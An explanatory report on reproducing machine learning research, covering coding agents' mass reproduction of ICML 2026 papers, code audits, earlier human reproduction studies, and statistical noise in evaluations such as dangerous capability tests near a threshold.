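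Accuracy, measured by NDCG, was about a fifteenth of the reported figure in the reproduction, but the ordinary prompt scored just as low, so FACTER itself is unlikely to be the cause. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues suggest the original study may have used a broader definition of a correct film or matched titles more loosely. They say their result does not invalidate the original.

To study the fairness method separately, they gave the model a list of 40 films to rank, which raised NDCG to 0.466 with an ordinary prompt and 0.438 with FACTER. With this list, a fixed instruction to be fair worked about as well as FACTER's growing list of rules. They could not rerun UP5, the main method the original paper compared against, because its trained checkpoints were missing and its public code had compatibility problems.

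The experiments took a modest 136 hours of computing. Much of the work was figuring out what the original authors had done, and the students could not settle everything even with the authors' help. Their conclusions also show why a single score would be misleading. They did not reproduce the accuracy claim, found partial support for the claims about other datasets and models, and found that the fairness claim depended largely on the moving threshold. This last finding applies directly to model reports, because when a new model triggers fewer warnings than its predecessor, readers need to know whether the developer moved the threshold.

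### Nineteen days with coding agents

The Hugging Face event ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026 and focused on ICML 2026 papers. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* describes the basic procedure as picking a paper, pointing a coding agent at it and publishing a logbook. A logbook is a public website with a page for each major claim, showing the commands the agent ran, their output and the agent's findings.

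Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* required agents to attempt a reproduction even when a paper came without code, data or a trained model. Where feasible, they had to run at least one substantial experiment for each empirical claim, and they had to label anything smaller as a "toy" test. They also had to publish their scripts and intermediate files and compare the scope and cost of their work with those of a full replication.

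Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. An automated judge assessed the claims, with these results:

| Outcome | Number of papers | Share of papers examined |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | about 510 | 23% |
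| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 | 11% |

The categories overlap because a paper can have one verified claim and one falsified claim. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because artefacts were missing or the tests were too small. Abid also gives a total of 35,908 extracted claims, which would be about 16 per paper examined. The logbooks of the two leading participants averaged between five and six claims, so the total probably counts some claims more than once or includes papers that nobody attempted.

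The top two accounts published 363 and 352 logbooks, or almost 19 a day each, while a student group in the course that Yildiz describes would have spent eight weeks on one paper. Many logbooks were much less thorough than the FACTER report, so this is not a fair comparison of output. Still, it suggests that the number of papers that can get at least a quick check is no longer limited by the number of people willing to do the work.

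Some of the checks found real errors. According to Abid, the confirmed problems included a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) that differed between the code and the theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens (the filler that makes inputs the same length). Some authors confirmed the findings and began making corrections.

### What the automated judge assessed

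The judge gave each claim in a logbook a verdict, and the verdicts determined the leaderboard. Under Hugging Face's published rules, a full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, a toy reproduction earned one and anything else earned nothing. Giving full reproductions and full falsifications the same score was sensible because participants had no reason to favour the original authors or to attack them. But an honest inconclusive result earned nothing, so participants had a reason to reach a firm conclusion. The organisers checked the prizewinners' results themselves.

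Hugging Face offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked for it, which is not enough to train a large model. Participants could use their own machines or pay for more computing, but many tests were still much smaller than the originals.

Some tests had almost no connection to the paper. In the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, a participant called JIghomena tested a paper about running language models on very long texts by giving Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, ten maths problems with two attempts at each. It got 30% right. JIghomena used the same kind of test with the same model for a paper about splitting a model's work between local devices and the cloud, and the model got 70% right. Neither result is evidence about the method in the paper. JIghomena labelled both tests as toy-scale and expected some points for them, although the judge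 may not have awarded any.

Negative results at small scale are also hard to use. *Repro*, a collection of files about a paper on matching photographs taken from different viewpoints, concludes that a claimed 18% success rate "does not reproduce at reduced scale". The method might fail at full scale too, or it might need more training than the participant could provide.

Abid reports that reviewers disproved several of the falsifications, and argues that agents still need people to spot faulty assumptions, interpret long-run behaviour and assess qualitative results. The judge's verdicts froze when the event ended, so the public board could still show a falsification that someone disproved afterwards. The papers behind the 23% figure are therefore best treated as candidates for a closer look.

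### When two reproducers disagree

The word "contested" suggests that the 242 papers with conflicting results are among those with a falsified or contested claim. If so, they make up nearly half of that group, which is a lot of disagreement, especially since only papers tried by at least two teams could have conflicting results.

A commenter replying to ProCreations, the second-place participant, rebuilt the leaderboard from the event's public data. The commenter found 405 claims, in 240 papers, that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. The same language model, GLM-5.2, had judged every logbook, so differences between judges could not explain these conflicts. Of the 267 claims that ProCreations had falsified, another participant had verified 142.

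The commenter traced one conflict to differences in what the two participants tested. A mathematical result in one paper was supposed to hold for values of a parameter up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested 2/3 itself, using 60 versions of the network with different widths, and the result failed. The other participant tested four lower values at three widths, and the result held, though they saw a near miss at 0.66 that they attributed to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its own conclusion, and the commenter wrote that "the verdict field describes the logbook, not the paper".

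This disagreement is easy to resolve, because a statement that fails at a value it explicitly includes is false as written. But a majority vote could easily have got it wrong, since the lower values are the more obvious ones to test. It is better to compare what each team did.

Conflicts can also arise before any experiment starts, when the agent decides what the paper claims. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) required an agent to turn each claim into a target and record evidence for it. They ran this procedure 12 times on four papers. According to the summary in *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the agents matched all 158 targets, but repeated runs divided the papers into targets differently and varied in how closely they matched the original numbers. A statistic such as "80% of claims reproduced" therefore depends partly on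 how the agent counted the claims.

*The reliability of replications* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of variation by having 85 independent human teams try to reproduce the same study of immigration and policy preferences, with teams randomly assigned to receive different materials. The ICML event had about three logbooks per paper, and participants chose their own papers and agents. Its conflicting results show that reproducers disagree, but can't be used to estimate how often two equally careful teams would.

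### Checking papers without rerunning them

An agent can also look for problems by comparing a paper with its code, which avoids much of the computation needed to rerun experiments. ReproRepo tests this ability on 1,149 papers by comparing the problems agents find with obstacles that people reported when they tried to use the code. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, found at least one problem related to a reported obstacle for about 90% of the papers, without running anything. It was less reliable at finding exactly where the fault was. The scoring behind the 90% figure is also fairly lenient, since a paper counts as a success even if the agent misses most of its reported obstacles.

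*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) applied a similar idea to 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Their system, AuditOwl, compares a paper's claims with its code and sometimes runs small checks. A separate pass then tries to refute the findings. AuditOwl found code for 87 of the papers and reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper. It found the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of the papers. The most common problems were incomplete code and differences between the paper and the code, like those that held up the FACTER team.

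Eleven researchers checked 120 of AuditOwl's findings and judged 1.7% to be incorrect, and 10% to be either incorrect or trivial. This is strong evidence that most of the findings are real. The researchers did not measure how many problems AuditOwl missed, which would have required auditing the papers independently. A discrepancy can also be harmless, for example if the paper misstates a setting but the code and the result are sound.

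This kind of audit is promising for dangerous capability evaluations because it does not require access to the model. Before publication, a developer could have an agent compare a draft model report with the evaluation code and logs. Such an agent might well have noticed the conflicting statements about checkpoints in the Mythos 5.1 system card.

### Who chooses the papers

The ICML figures cannot be a success rate for machine learning, because participants chose the papers and nobody knows how the chosen papers differ from the rest.

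Alpha-Search's *ICML 2026 Spotlight* (2026) gives the number of accepted papers as 6,636, so the event covered about a third of them. Even if every verdict was right, the event alone shows only that between 17% and 84% of accepted papers had at least one claim that an agent could verify. The share would be 17% if none of the other 4,410 papers had such a claim, and 84% if all of them did.

Participants' motives probably biased the results in both directions. Those who wanted points did best with papers whose claims took little compute to test, such as a theorem that a laptop can check numerically. Papers with public code were also easier to work on, and their authors may be more careful than average. Favoring either kind of paper would make the field look more reproducible than it is. But a prize for the best falsification would have attracted some people to papers that looked weak.

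Suspicion also influences which papers people examine for the MLRC. One of its outstanding papers for 2026 critiques min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word that an earlier paper had presented at ICLR 2025. In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) recounts that a colleague spent three months trying to improve on min-p and found that almost any such method could look like the best one if the researcher did not control for how much tuning each method received. The group then examined the original paper more closely. This is a good way to find errors, since people who try to build on a result have the knowledge and motive to notice problems. But papers that people choose because they already doubt them will fail more often than average.

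Student projects tend to have the opposite bias. The course Yildiz describes used papers with reasonable computing demands, which excludes much of the work on large models. Students who make no progress may also never publish a report.

Estimating a failure rate requires a list of papers selected in advance and an outcome for each, including abandoned attempts. The AuditOwl study comes closest, because Iversen and colleagues chose their 100 papers at random from those with experiments. Its figures can therefore represent that year's NeurIPS papers with experiments, within the margin of error of a small sample. But they measure whether the code supports the paper, and a paper with missing code may still be correct.

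Selection would be an even bigger problem for dangerous capability evaluations if developers decided which ones outsiders could rerun. A company could offer the tests it was most confident about, and reproducing those successfully would be weak evidence about the others. An outside body could avoid this by choosing the tests itself, preferably after the developer has published the results.

### Labour and access

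Agents do best when the original team has already deposited everything, as many economists do by publishing a replication package with their data and code. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model on 4,452 such packages from five journals. Few journals could have paid people to check thousands of packages in this way. The model flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78% of the packages), though a discrepancy may be as small as one wrong number in an appendix. In 496 articles, it also found a way to do a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy.

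Machine learning artefacts are often incomplete, and agents can replace some of what is missing. They can rewrite code from a description, as the ICML event's instructions required, and try several interpretations of an unclear sentence. They cannot recover a fact that exists only in the original team's records. An agent working on FACTER could have tested 20 definitions of a correct film and found one that gave an NDCG of 0.445, but the match would not prove that the original paper used that definition. An agent that tried enough alternatives could also match a number that was wrong.

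Agents mainly help with one of the five conditions for ordinary reproduction, an affordable rerun, and they reduce only the cost of labour. Someone still has to pay for the computing. Whether the system is available and the materials are public depends on the original team.

The ICML rules allowed participants to replace a commercial model with an open model of a similar class and still receive credit for a full reproduction, provided the paper was not about the commercial model. This is reasonable for a paper about, say, a new way to organise a team of agents, but it does not work for a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests the model itself. A coding agent could probably rebuild the software for Anthropic's virology test in a day, but it would still lack the questions, the answer key and the model checkpoint.

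## How often papers could be reproduced: studies of 255 and 30 papers

The ICML event could not show how often machine learning papers can be reproduced, but two slower studies come closer to doing so. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, drew on his notes about 255 papers he had tried to implement without the original code, including those he failed to reproduce. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, picked 30 papers in advance, allowed each the same amount of time, and used the original code whenever it was public.

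### One researcher and 255 papers

Raff wrote JSAT, a library of machine learning algorithms, and most of his attempts began as work on it. The papers date from 1984 to 2017, and each proposed at least one new algorithm. He started on them between 2012 and 2017, writing his own code from the text with the help of standard libraries. If he looked at the authors' code before succeeding, he dropped the paper from the study. He also left out papers by friends, colleagues and advisers.

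He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. What counted as confirmation depended on the claim:

- If a paper reported a speed-up of several hundred times, he only had to match the order of magnitude, so 300 times would do for a reported 700.
- If a paper ranked its method against others, 90% of the rankings had to hold. A method that the paper put first on 95% of tasks would have to come first on about 86% of them. (Raff's own worked example gives 81%, which looks like a slip.)
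- As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the reported ones, and he judged things like generated images by eye.

By this rule he reproduced 162 of the 255 papers, or 63.5%. The rule is fairly generous, since a paper could pass with a quarter of its claims unconfirmed.

The rate probably overstates how reproducible machine learning papers are as a whole. Many of the papers described well-known algorithms that other people had already implemented, and Raff could consult lecture notes about them. He also dropped papers after looking at their code, which probably removed some of the difficult cases. However, someone else might have succeeded where he failed. He reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning but none of the six on Bayesian methods or the four on fairness, and he warns that he is not an expert in all of these topics.

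The rate also depends on how long someone keeps trying to reproduce a paper. In a follow-up, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, Raff (2020) used the dates in his notes and in JSAT's code history to work out how long 90 of the 162 successes had taken. The median was 53.5 days and the mean 218.8, and the longest effort in the original study took four and a half years. These are calendar days that include long breaks, so they are a poor measure of hours worked. But if he had given up on every paper after two months, he would have recorded nearly half of these successes as failures. Raff therefore prefers to treat a failure as a paper that nobody has reproduced yet.

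### Which features went with success

Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested whether each one was associated with success. Ten were, at the usual 5% level. With 26 tests, one or two would probably pass by luck, but most of the ten associations are much too strong for that. These are some of the counts from his appendix:

| Feature of the paper | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|
| Raff needed one reading | 45 of 45 (100%) |
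| Two or three readings | 70 of 78 (90%) |
| Four or five readings | 33 of 57 (58%) |
| Six or more readings | 14 of 75 (19%) |
| Hyperparameters specified | 138 of 192 (72%) |
| Hyperparameters not specified | 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Mainly theoretical | 31 of 84 (37%) |
| Mainly empirical | 66 of 80 (82.5%) |
| Needed a computing cluster | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Authors' code public | 92 of 136 (68%) |
| Authors' code not public | 70 of 119 (59%) |

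Raff measured readability by how many times he read a paper, and this had the strongest association with reproducibility of any feature of the papers themselves. The association is partly circular, because he counted readings up to the point where he felt he had implemented the whole algorithm, and a paper he could not get working gave him more reasons to reread it. The result on hyperparameters is more useful, because anyone can check whether a paper gives its settings.

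Raff reproduced 14 of the 17 papers whose pseudocode (an outline of an algorithm, written partway between English and a programming language) was nearly as detailed as real code. He reproduced 73% of the papers with no pseudocode, but only 40% of those whose pseudocode listed terse steps and referred the reader elsewhere for details. A checklist that recorded only whether a paper had pseudocode would not have shown this difference.

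Papers with more tables were reproduced more often, possibly because tables give the reader exact numbers to match. Papers with more equations per page were reproduced less often. The year of publication, the conference or journal, and the presence of an appendix made no detectable difference.

Public code was also not associated with whether a paper could be reproduced. Raff did not open the code, so he could only test whether authors who publish code also write papers that are easier to follow, not whether having the code helps.

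He did not record why attempts failed, but he recalled the main causes as ambiguous notation, missing steps, derivatives he had to work out himself, and minor settings that made a large difference. He rarely suspected that the reported results were false.

### Forty hours for each paper

Gundersen and colleagues took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, as the citation counts stood in January 2018. They sorted the papers by what the authors had made public, using four types that *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* also sets out:

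| Type | Public besides the text | Papers | Reproduced at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Description | nothing | 8, including any R2 papers | not attempted |
| R2 Code | code | grouped with R1 | not attempted |
| R3 Data | data | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| R4 Experiment | code and data | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The team excluded eight papers because it could not realistically get the data or hardware. One was the paper on AlphaGo, the system that Pineau and colleagues had used as evidence that expensive work can be reproduced.

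The team allowed itself 40 hours of focused work on each of the other 22 papers. It defined an experiment as one method run on one dataset. It started with an important experiment and moved on to the next if time remained. A result was "identical" if the numbers matched, "consistent" if they differed but led to the same conclusion, and a failure otherwise. A paper was a success if every experiment the team completed was identical or consistent, and a partial success if some were and some failed. The team did not write to the authors, reasoning that the published material should be enough.

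Six papers were successes and five were partial successes, which together make up half of the 22. The paper's abstract and its table of individual results both show this tally. The table in the 2024 preprint instead listed one success and nine partial successes, and only five of the seven papers with code and data passed. One of the other two was labeled "failed" even though none of its completed experiments had failed. The published version corrects this. Readers could spot the mistake because the table included each paper's share of matching experiments alongside its verdict.

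In the same table, one paper counts as a "success" although the team completed only one of its ten experiments. The rounded percentages imply that the team completed 45 of the 90 experiments in the seven papers with code and data, and reproduced 20 of them. For the 15 papers with data alone, they imply that the team completed 74 of 255 experiments and reproduced 41. As a share of completed experiments, the papers with data alone did slightly better, with 55% reproduced against 44%.

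This reversal deserves little weight, because one paper with code accounts for 24 of the failures, one paper without code accounts for 34 of the successes, and experiments in the same paper tend to succeed or fail together. Counting by paper is reasonable, but the 86% means that the team got something to work in six papers out of seven, which is much less than reproducing 86% of their results.

### How firm is the gap?

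With seven papers in one group and 15 in the other, chance could explain a good deal. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true rates that fit a small count. For an observed proportion p from n papers, the 95% interval runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This gives about 49% to 97% for six out of seven, and about 15% to 58% for five out of 15. The intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't rule out a real difference, so comparing the two groups directly is more informative. If code made no difference and which 11 of the 22 reproductions succeeded was down to chance, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test). If one fewer reproduction with code had succeeded, this would be about 17%.

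Other factors may also explain part of the apparent benefit of sharing code. Authors chose whether to publish their code, and those who did may have been more careful or used simpler methods. The time limit also favoured papers with code, because a team with working code can start running experiments almost at once, while a team without it may spend the 40 hours writing a program. Gundersen's team completed no experiments for five of the 15 papers that shared only data, in three cases because it ran out of time. Of the ten for which it completed at least one experiment, it fully or partly reproduced five.

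Raff's 63.5% fits this explanation. He also worked without the authors' code, but he knew his area well and could return to a paper for years. His rate and the lower one found after 40 hours can therefore both be right.

The 86% figure is at the optimistic end, as other studies found much lower rates for papers with public code. Gundersen and colleagues cite three earlier studies that repeated 25%, 26% and 32% of their selected papers by running the shared materials. The 25% also comes from a very small sample, eight papers on language processing with open code and data. These studies defined success differently, and few of them would have accepted one successful experiment out of ten.

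The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. Code contains thousands of small decisions that a paper has no room for, and 12 of the 22 papers described their implementation ambiguously. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of evidence on open research, cites work by Laurinavichyute and colleagues, who found that data-sharing policies alone led to limited improvements but that reproducibility rose greatly when authors also shared code.

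### Untidy code and badly specified data

Gundersen and colleagues recorded 20 types of problem. Those that prevented reproduction mostly concerned data. In five papers, the dataset described in the text did not match the version online, and four papers did not explain how the data had been divided for training and testing. The team reproduced none of these papers. A second team that unknowingly uses different data is running a different experiment, however carefully it writes the program. Anthropic's virology test has two versions, and an outsider who had the wrong one would face the same problem.

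Problems with code seemed to matter far less. The team at least partly reproduced all three papers for which it could not tell which version of the code the authors had used. It also reproduced four of the five that included code for the method but not for the experiments. But it failed to reproduce the two papers that supplied only compiled programs, which a computer can run but a person cannot read.

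Gundersen and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that the quality of code documentation is not important as long as the code is public. Only the seven papers with public code could have untidy public code, and the team had already counted six of them as reproduced. Problems with code were therefore bound to look harmless. Missing code also stopped the team from finishing four of the seven, but three of those four still passed because the scoring ignores unfinished experiments. A safer conclusion is that messy code is much better than none but limits how much a second team can check.

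Gundersen's team also found no link between missing hyperparameters and failure to reproduce a paper, whereas Raff found a clear one. One likely reason is that some of the papers Gundersen's team studied came with code, which often contains settings that the text omits.

*A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022) argues that conferences have settled on code as a sign of reproducibility, although it mainly makes reruns easier and creates new problems for independent reproduction. Its main examples are word2vec, a method for representing words as lists of numbers, and Adam, a popular algorithm for training models. It contends that having the code for these methods did not help researchers understand them, or even delayed that understanding. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* makes the compatible point that a conclusion no longer depends on one program or one dataset once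 a team has reached it again with new code and new data. Shared artefacts are therefore the best way to check whether a reported number is right, but reimplementation is a better test of the underlying idea.

The advantage of shared artefacts over description depends on the first three of the five conditions for ordinary reproduction: an available system, publishable materials and an affordable rerun. When these conditions were not met, reproduction failed or was not attempted. Raff reproduced none of the papers that needed a cluster, even though he had some access to one, and Gundersen's team set aside the papers with closed data. The four types do not include the model, because in papers from 2012 to 2016 a second team could usually train it from the code and data. Gundersen and colleagues warn that experiments on large language models whose code and training data are private may be almost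 impossible to reproduce independently.

### Applying two rates to a decade of papers

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used Gundersen's rates to estimate how reproducible the whole field has become. (Gundersen is also one of the authors.) They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences and note whether each one linked to its code, used public data and described its experiments in various other ways. The following figures are for the 92% of papers that were empirical:

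| | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | 13% | 69% |
| Open data | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| Estimated to be reproducible | 28% | 64% |

The first four rows are good evidence of a large change. Coakley and colleagues checked the model's answers by hand on 160 random papers, and 89% of those it had marked as having open code did. However, they counted a link in the text as open code and did not test whether it worked or what it led to.

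The last row is a calculation, since nobody reran any of the 56,800 papers. For each year, they multiplied the share of papers with code and data by 86%, multiplied the share with open data alone by 33%, and added the two. For 2024 this is 0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27%, or about 64%, which matches the share of papers with code and data only by coincidence.

Coakley and colleagues write that their estimate can exclude papers with private data, whose reproducibility is unknown. But their calculation counts all of those papers as irreproducible. Excluding them would give about 42% for 2014 and 70% for 2024. The rise would be 28 percentage points instead of 36, because part of the original increase came from the shrinking share of papers with private data.

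The two rates are also very uncertain. Using the low ends of both Wilson intervals gives 14% for 2014 and 35% for 2024, and using the high ends gives 44% and 78%. The estimate rises in both cases, and it would still rise by about eight points if the rate for papers with code were at the bottom of its range and the rate for the others at the top. The estimates also assume that the rates stayed the same for a decade, and the ranges don't include the uncertainty in that assumption. The rates come from highly cited papers published between 2012 and 2016. A typical paper from 2024 may involve much larger models and much more computing, but coding agents have made it easier to repair other people's programs.

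These estimates depend heavily on the 86%, which comes from only seven papers. Replacing it with the 25% from the study of eight language papers, and keeping the 33%, would give 22% for 2014 and 25% for 2024, which is almost no change. This calculation mixes two standards of success and is not a serious estimate, but it is reason enough to cite this study for the growth in open code and data and not for the 64%.

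Coakley and colleagues also examined whether checklists had contributed to the growth. For seven kinds of information at five conferences, they compared the yearly rate of improvement before and after each conference introduced its checklist or guideline. The rate went up in 15 of the 35 cases, about as many as expected by chance. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with open code rose by 5.0 percentage points a year before the 2019 checklist and 4.9 a year afterwards. This weakens the case that the NeurIPS programme caused the growth in code sharing, although growth might have slowed without it. Computing hardware was the clear exception, as the share of NeurIPS papers describing it rose by less than one point a year before the checklist and nearly 12 afterwards. As in the trial at PLOS ONE, the checklist seems to have worked best for a detail that authors could easily add at the end.

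### Writing to the authors

Raff emailed authors about 50 papers and got a reply about 26. He reproduced 22 of those 26 (85%) but only one of the 24 whose authors never answered (4%). No other feature he studied predicted success as well on its own as an author's reply.

The gap does not measure the effect of a reply. Raff often wrote to authors because something was missing or unclear, so the 50 papers were probably harder than the rest. He reproduced 23 of them (46%), compared with 139 of the other 205 (68%). Authors who reply may also write more clearly than those who don't, remember the work better or be more likely to still have their files. Raff adds that a reply may have encouraged him to keep trying. Gundersen and colleagues describe his result as a rise from 63.5% to 84% after he contacted the authors, but these percentages describe different sets of papers. The 63.5% covers all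 255, including the 26 with replies.

To isolate the effect of authors' help, a team has to finish its own attempt before asking for it. Hardwicke and colleagues (2018) did this in *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, using 35 psychology articles that had usable public data. They repeated the published analyses and got matching results for 11 articles (31%). They then wrote to the authors about every remaining problem, and the help they received resolved another 11, raising the success rate to 63%. Every author helped, so differences between those who reply and those who don't cannot explain the increase.

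The group's next study, *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, covered 25 articles that had earned a journal's badge for sharing data. The team reproduced nine on its own and six more with the authors' help. Three sets of authors gave no substantive response, and seven articles still had discrepancies even after their authors got involved. The main cause was unclear reporting of the analysis.

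Help from the authors resolved 11 of the 24 articles that the team could not reproduce alone in the first study, and six of 16 in the second. These are more believable estimates of how much such help matters than the gap in Raff's figures, though recalculating statistics from shared data is easier than rebuilding an algorithm. *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, a study of medical reviews, includes 22 cases in which authors supplied data or code on request, but in seven of them the new material added nothing to what was in the article. Help from FACTER's authors also left some questions unresolved.

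Contact with authors can help even when materials can't be published, because an author can answer a question or send a file in private. This makes it attractive for evaluations with secret test questions. The second team must still be able to run the system, since advice about settings is useless without access to the model. The author must also want to help. In ordinary research the fifth condition makes that likely, because someone who has reported a high score would usually be glad to see another team reach it. A developer that has reported a low score on a dangerous capability has less reason to help an outsider who is looking for a higher one.

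## Random variation and data leakage: what a rerun can and cannot show

A second team with the code, the data and the authors' help can still get a different number from the one in the paper. Often neither team has made a mistake. Training a model involves random choices, and a language model may answer the same question differently each time. A second team can also reproduce a wrong number exactly, if the error is in the experiment that both teams ran.

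The score on a dangerous capability evaluation may be within a few percentage points of a threshold, so readers need to know how much it could vary by chance. A developer that would prefer a low score may also get one from an honest but weak test, and rerunning that test will give much the same score.

### Ten runs of one program

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) examined why results in this field were hard to repeat. They used simulated robots, including HalfCheetah, a two-legged figure that earns reward by running.

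A number called a seed determines the random weights that training starts from and the other random choices made during training. Henderson and colleagues trained the TRPO algorithm on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves (plots of reward against the amount of training) in each group. The two averages looked as though they came from different algorithms. A t-test comparing them, averaged over all of training, gave p = 0.0016.

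A p-value that small would normally persuade readers that one method was better, but here both groups used the same method. The exact figure deserves some caution because ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a few of those splits will look extreme by chance. Still, published comparisons used equally few runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that all the deep reinforcement learning papers Henderson's team reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, as had the team itself. Henderson and colleagues add that some researchers reported only their best few runs.

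With so few runs, even a large difference may be due to chance. On a simulated walking robot, the algorithm ACKTR collected 44% more reward on average than DDPG, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from −81% to 112%.

The choice of code also affected the results. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same main settings and got average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205. A team that wrote its own version and got 205 would have no good reason to accuse the original researchers of error or misconduct.

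Henderson and colleagues recommend doing many runs with different seeds, testing for statistical significance and reporting all the settings. They suggest choosing the number of runs with a power analysis, which estimates how many a researcher needs to detect a difference of a given size. They do not give a fixed number because some tasks are much noisier than others.

More runs can't fix a score that measures the wrong thing. In another simulation, called Swimmer, a program that curls up and flails gets a reward of about 130, and its learning curve rises as if it had learned to swim. Video replays showed that it hadn't, but further runs could easily have given the same reward.

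### Where the variation comes from

The seed is only one source of variation. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared several sources on two image tasks, two language tasks and one protein-binding task. For each source in the training process, they changed the random choices 200 times and held everything else fixed.

The largest source of variance was the sample of data used for training and testing. The random starting weights usually caused less than half as much, and the hyperparameter search caused about as much as the starting weights. The combined variation was about as large as the improvements that new methods typically claim over old ones. A researcher who changed only the starting weights would therefore miss much of the uncertainty.

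Bouthillier and colleagues recommend that researchers vary as many sources of randomness as they can at once, including the hyperparameter search. They also recommend comparing methods by how often one beats the other in a single run, as well as by their averages, and testing on several random splits of the data instead of one fixed test set.

Only part of this applies to a dangerous capability evaluation, because the developer tests a finished checkpoint without retraining it. Two sources of chance remain. The model's answers vary from run to run, and the test contains only some of the possible questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these prediction noise and data noise.

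Prediction noise can be substantial for agents, which take many steps to complete a task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It ran each of 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word) ten times. The gap between the best and worst runs of the same combination ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

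The variation remained even at a temperature of zero, which should in theory make a model give the same answer every time. Tiny differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic can change a word, and that word may lead an agent to try a different solution. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text.

Averaging over 500 tasks hides how much the result on a single task can change between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. Some dangerous capability evaluations consist of only a few long tasks, such as the two written virology tasks in Anthropic's system card. A single run of such an evaluation could be very misleading.

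### A score of 52% against a threshold of 60%

Suppose a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards if a model can answer at least 60% of a certain kind of question. The developer tests the model once on 100 such questions, and it gets 52 right. Has the developer shown that the model is below the threshold?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The threshold concerns the model's success rate on the larger set, and the score is an estimate of it. For answers that are either right or wrong, the standard error of the estimate is

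√(0.52 × 0.48 / 100) ≈ 0.050, or 5 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so its upper end is 52 + 1.96 × 5.0, or about 62%. The score therefore does not rule out a true rate of 60% or slightly more. A model with a true rate of exactly 60% would score 52 or lower on about 6% of such tests. The best estimate is still 52%, and the model is more likely to be under the 60% threshold than over it. But for the whole interval to lie below 60%, the model would need to score 50 or lower.

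Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this standard formula usually makes error bars too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The problem is small in this example, where the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, has an upper end of 61.5%. It is much worse for short tests with extreme results. If a model fails all ten attempts at a cyber attack, the standard formula gives an error of zero, as if the result were certain, while the Wilson interval extends to a success rate of 28%.

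Error bars are also too narrow if the questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one experiment. A model that misunderstands the experiment may get all of them wrong, so the test provides less information than the same number of unrelated questions would. Miller calculated the correction for Anthropic models on three public tests, and it multiplied the standard error by 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1. Multiplying by 1.9 in the example would raise the upper end of the interval from 62% to about 71%.

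### How far a second run may differ

If an outsider repeats the test under the same conditions, the expected gap between the two scores depends on how much of the error comes from variation in the model's answers and how much from the choice of questions.

Miller works through a simple case in which the questions range evenly from impossible to certain for the model. The variance per question is then 1/6 from the answers and 1/12 from the choice of questions, which adds up to 1/4. A rerun on the same 100 questions is subject only to the variation in answers, and both runs have it, so the standard error of the difference between them is

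√(2 × 1/6 / 100) ≈ 0.058.

Multiplying by 1.96 shows that the two scores may differ by about 11 points. With 100 fresh questions of the same kind, the 1/6 becomes 1/4, and the difference may be about 14 points. After a first score of 52, an equally careful second run would usually score between 41 and 63 on the same questions, or between 38 and 66 on fresh ones. The second run would reach the threshold of 60 roughly one time in ten on the same questions and one time in seven on fresh ones.

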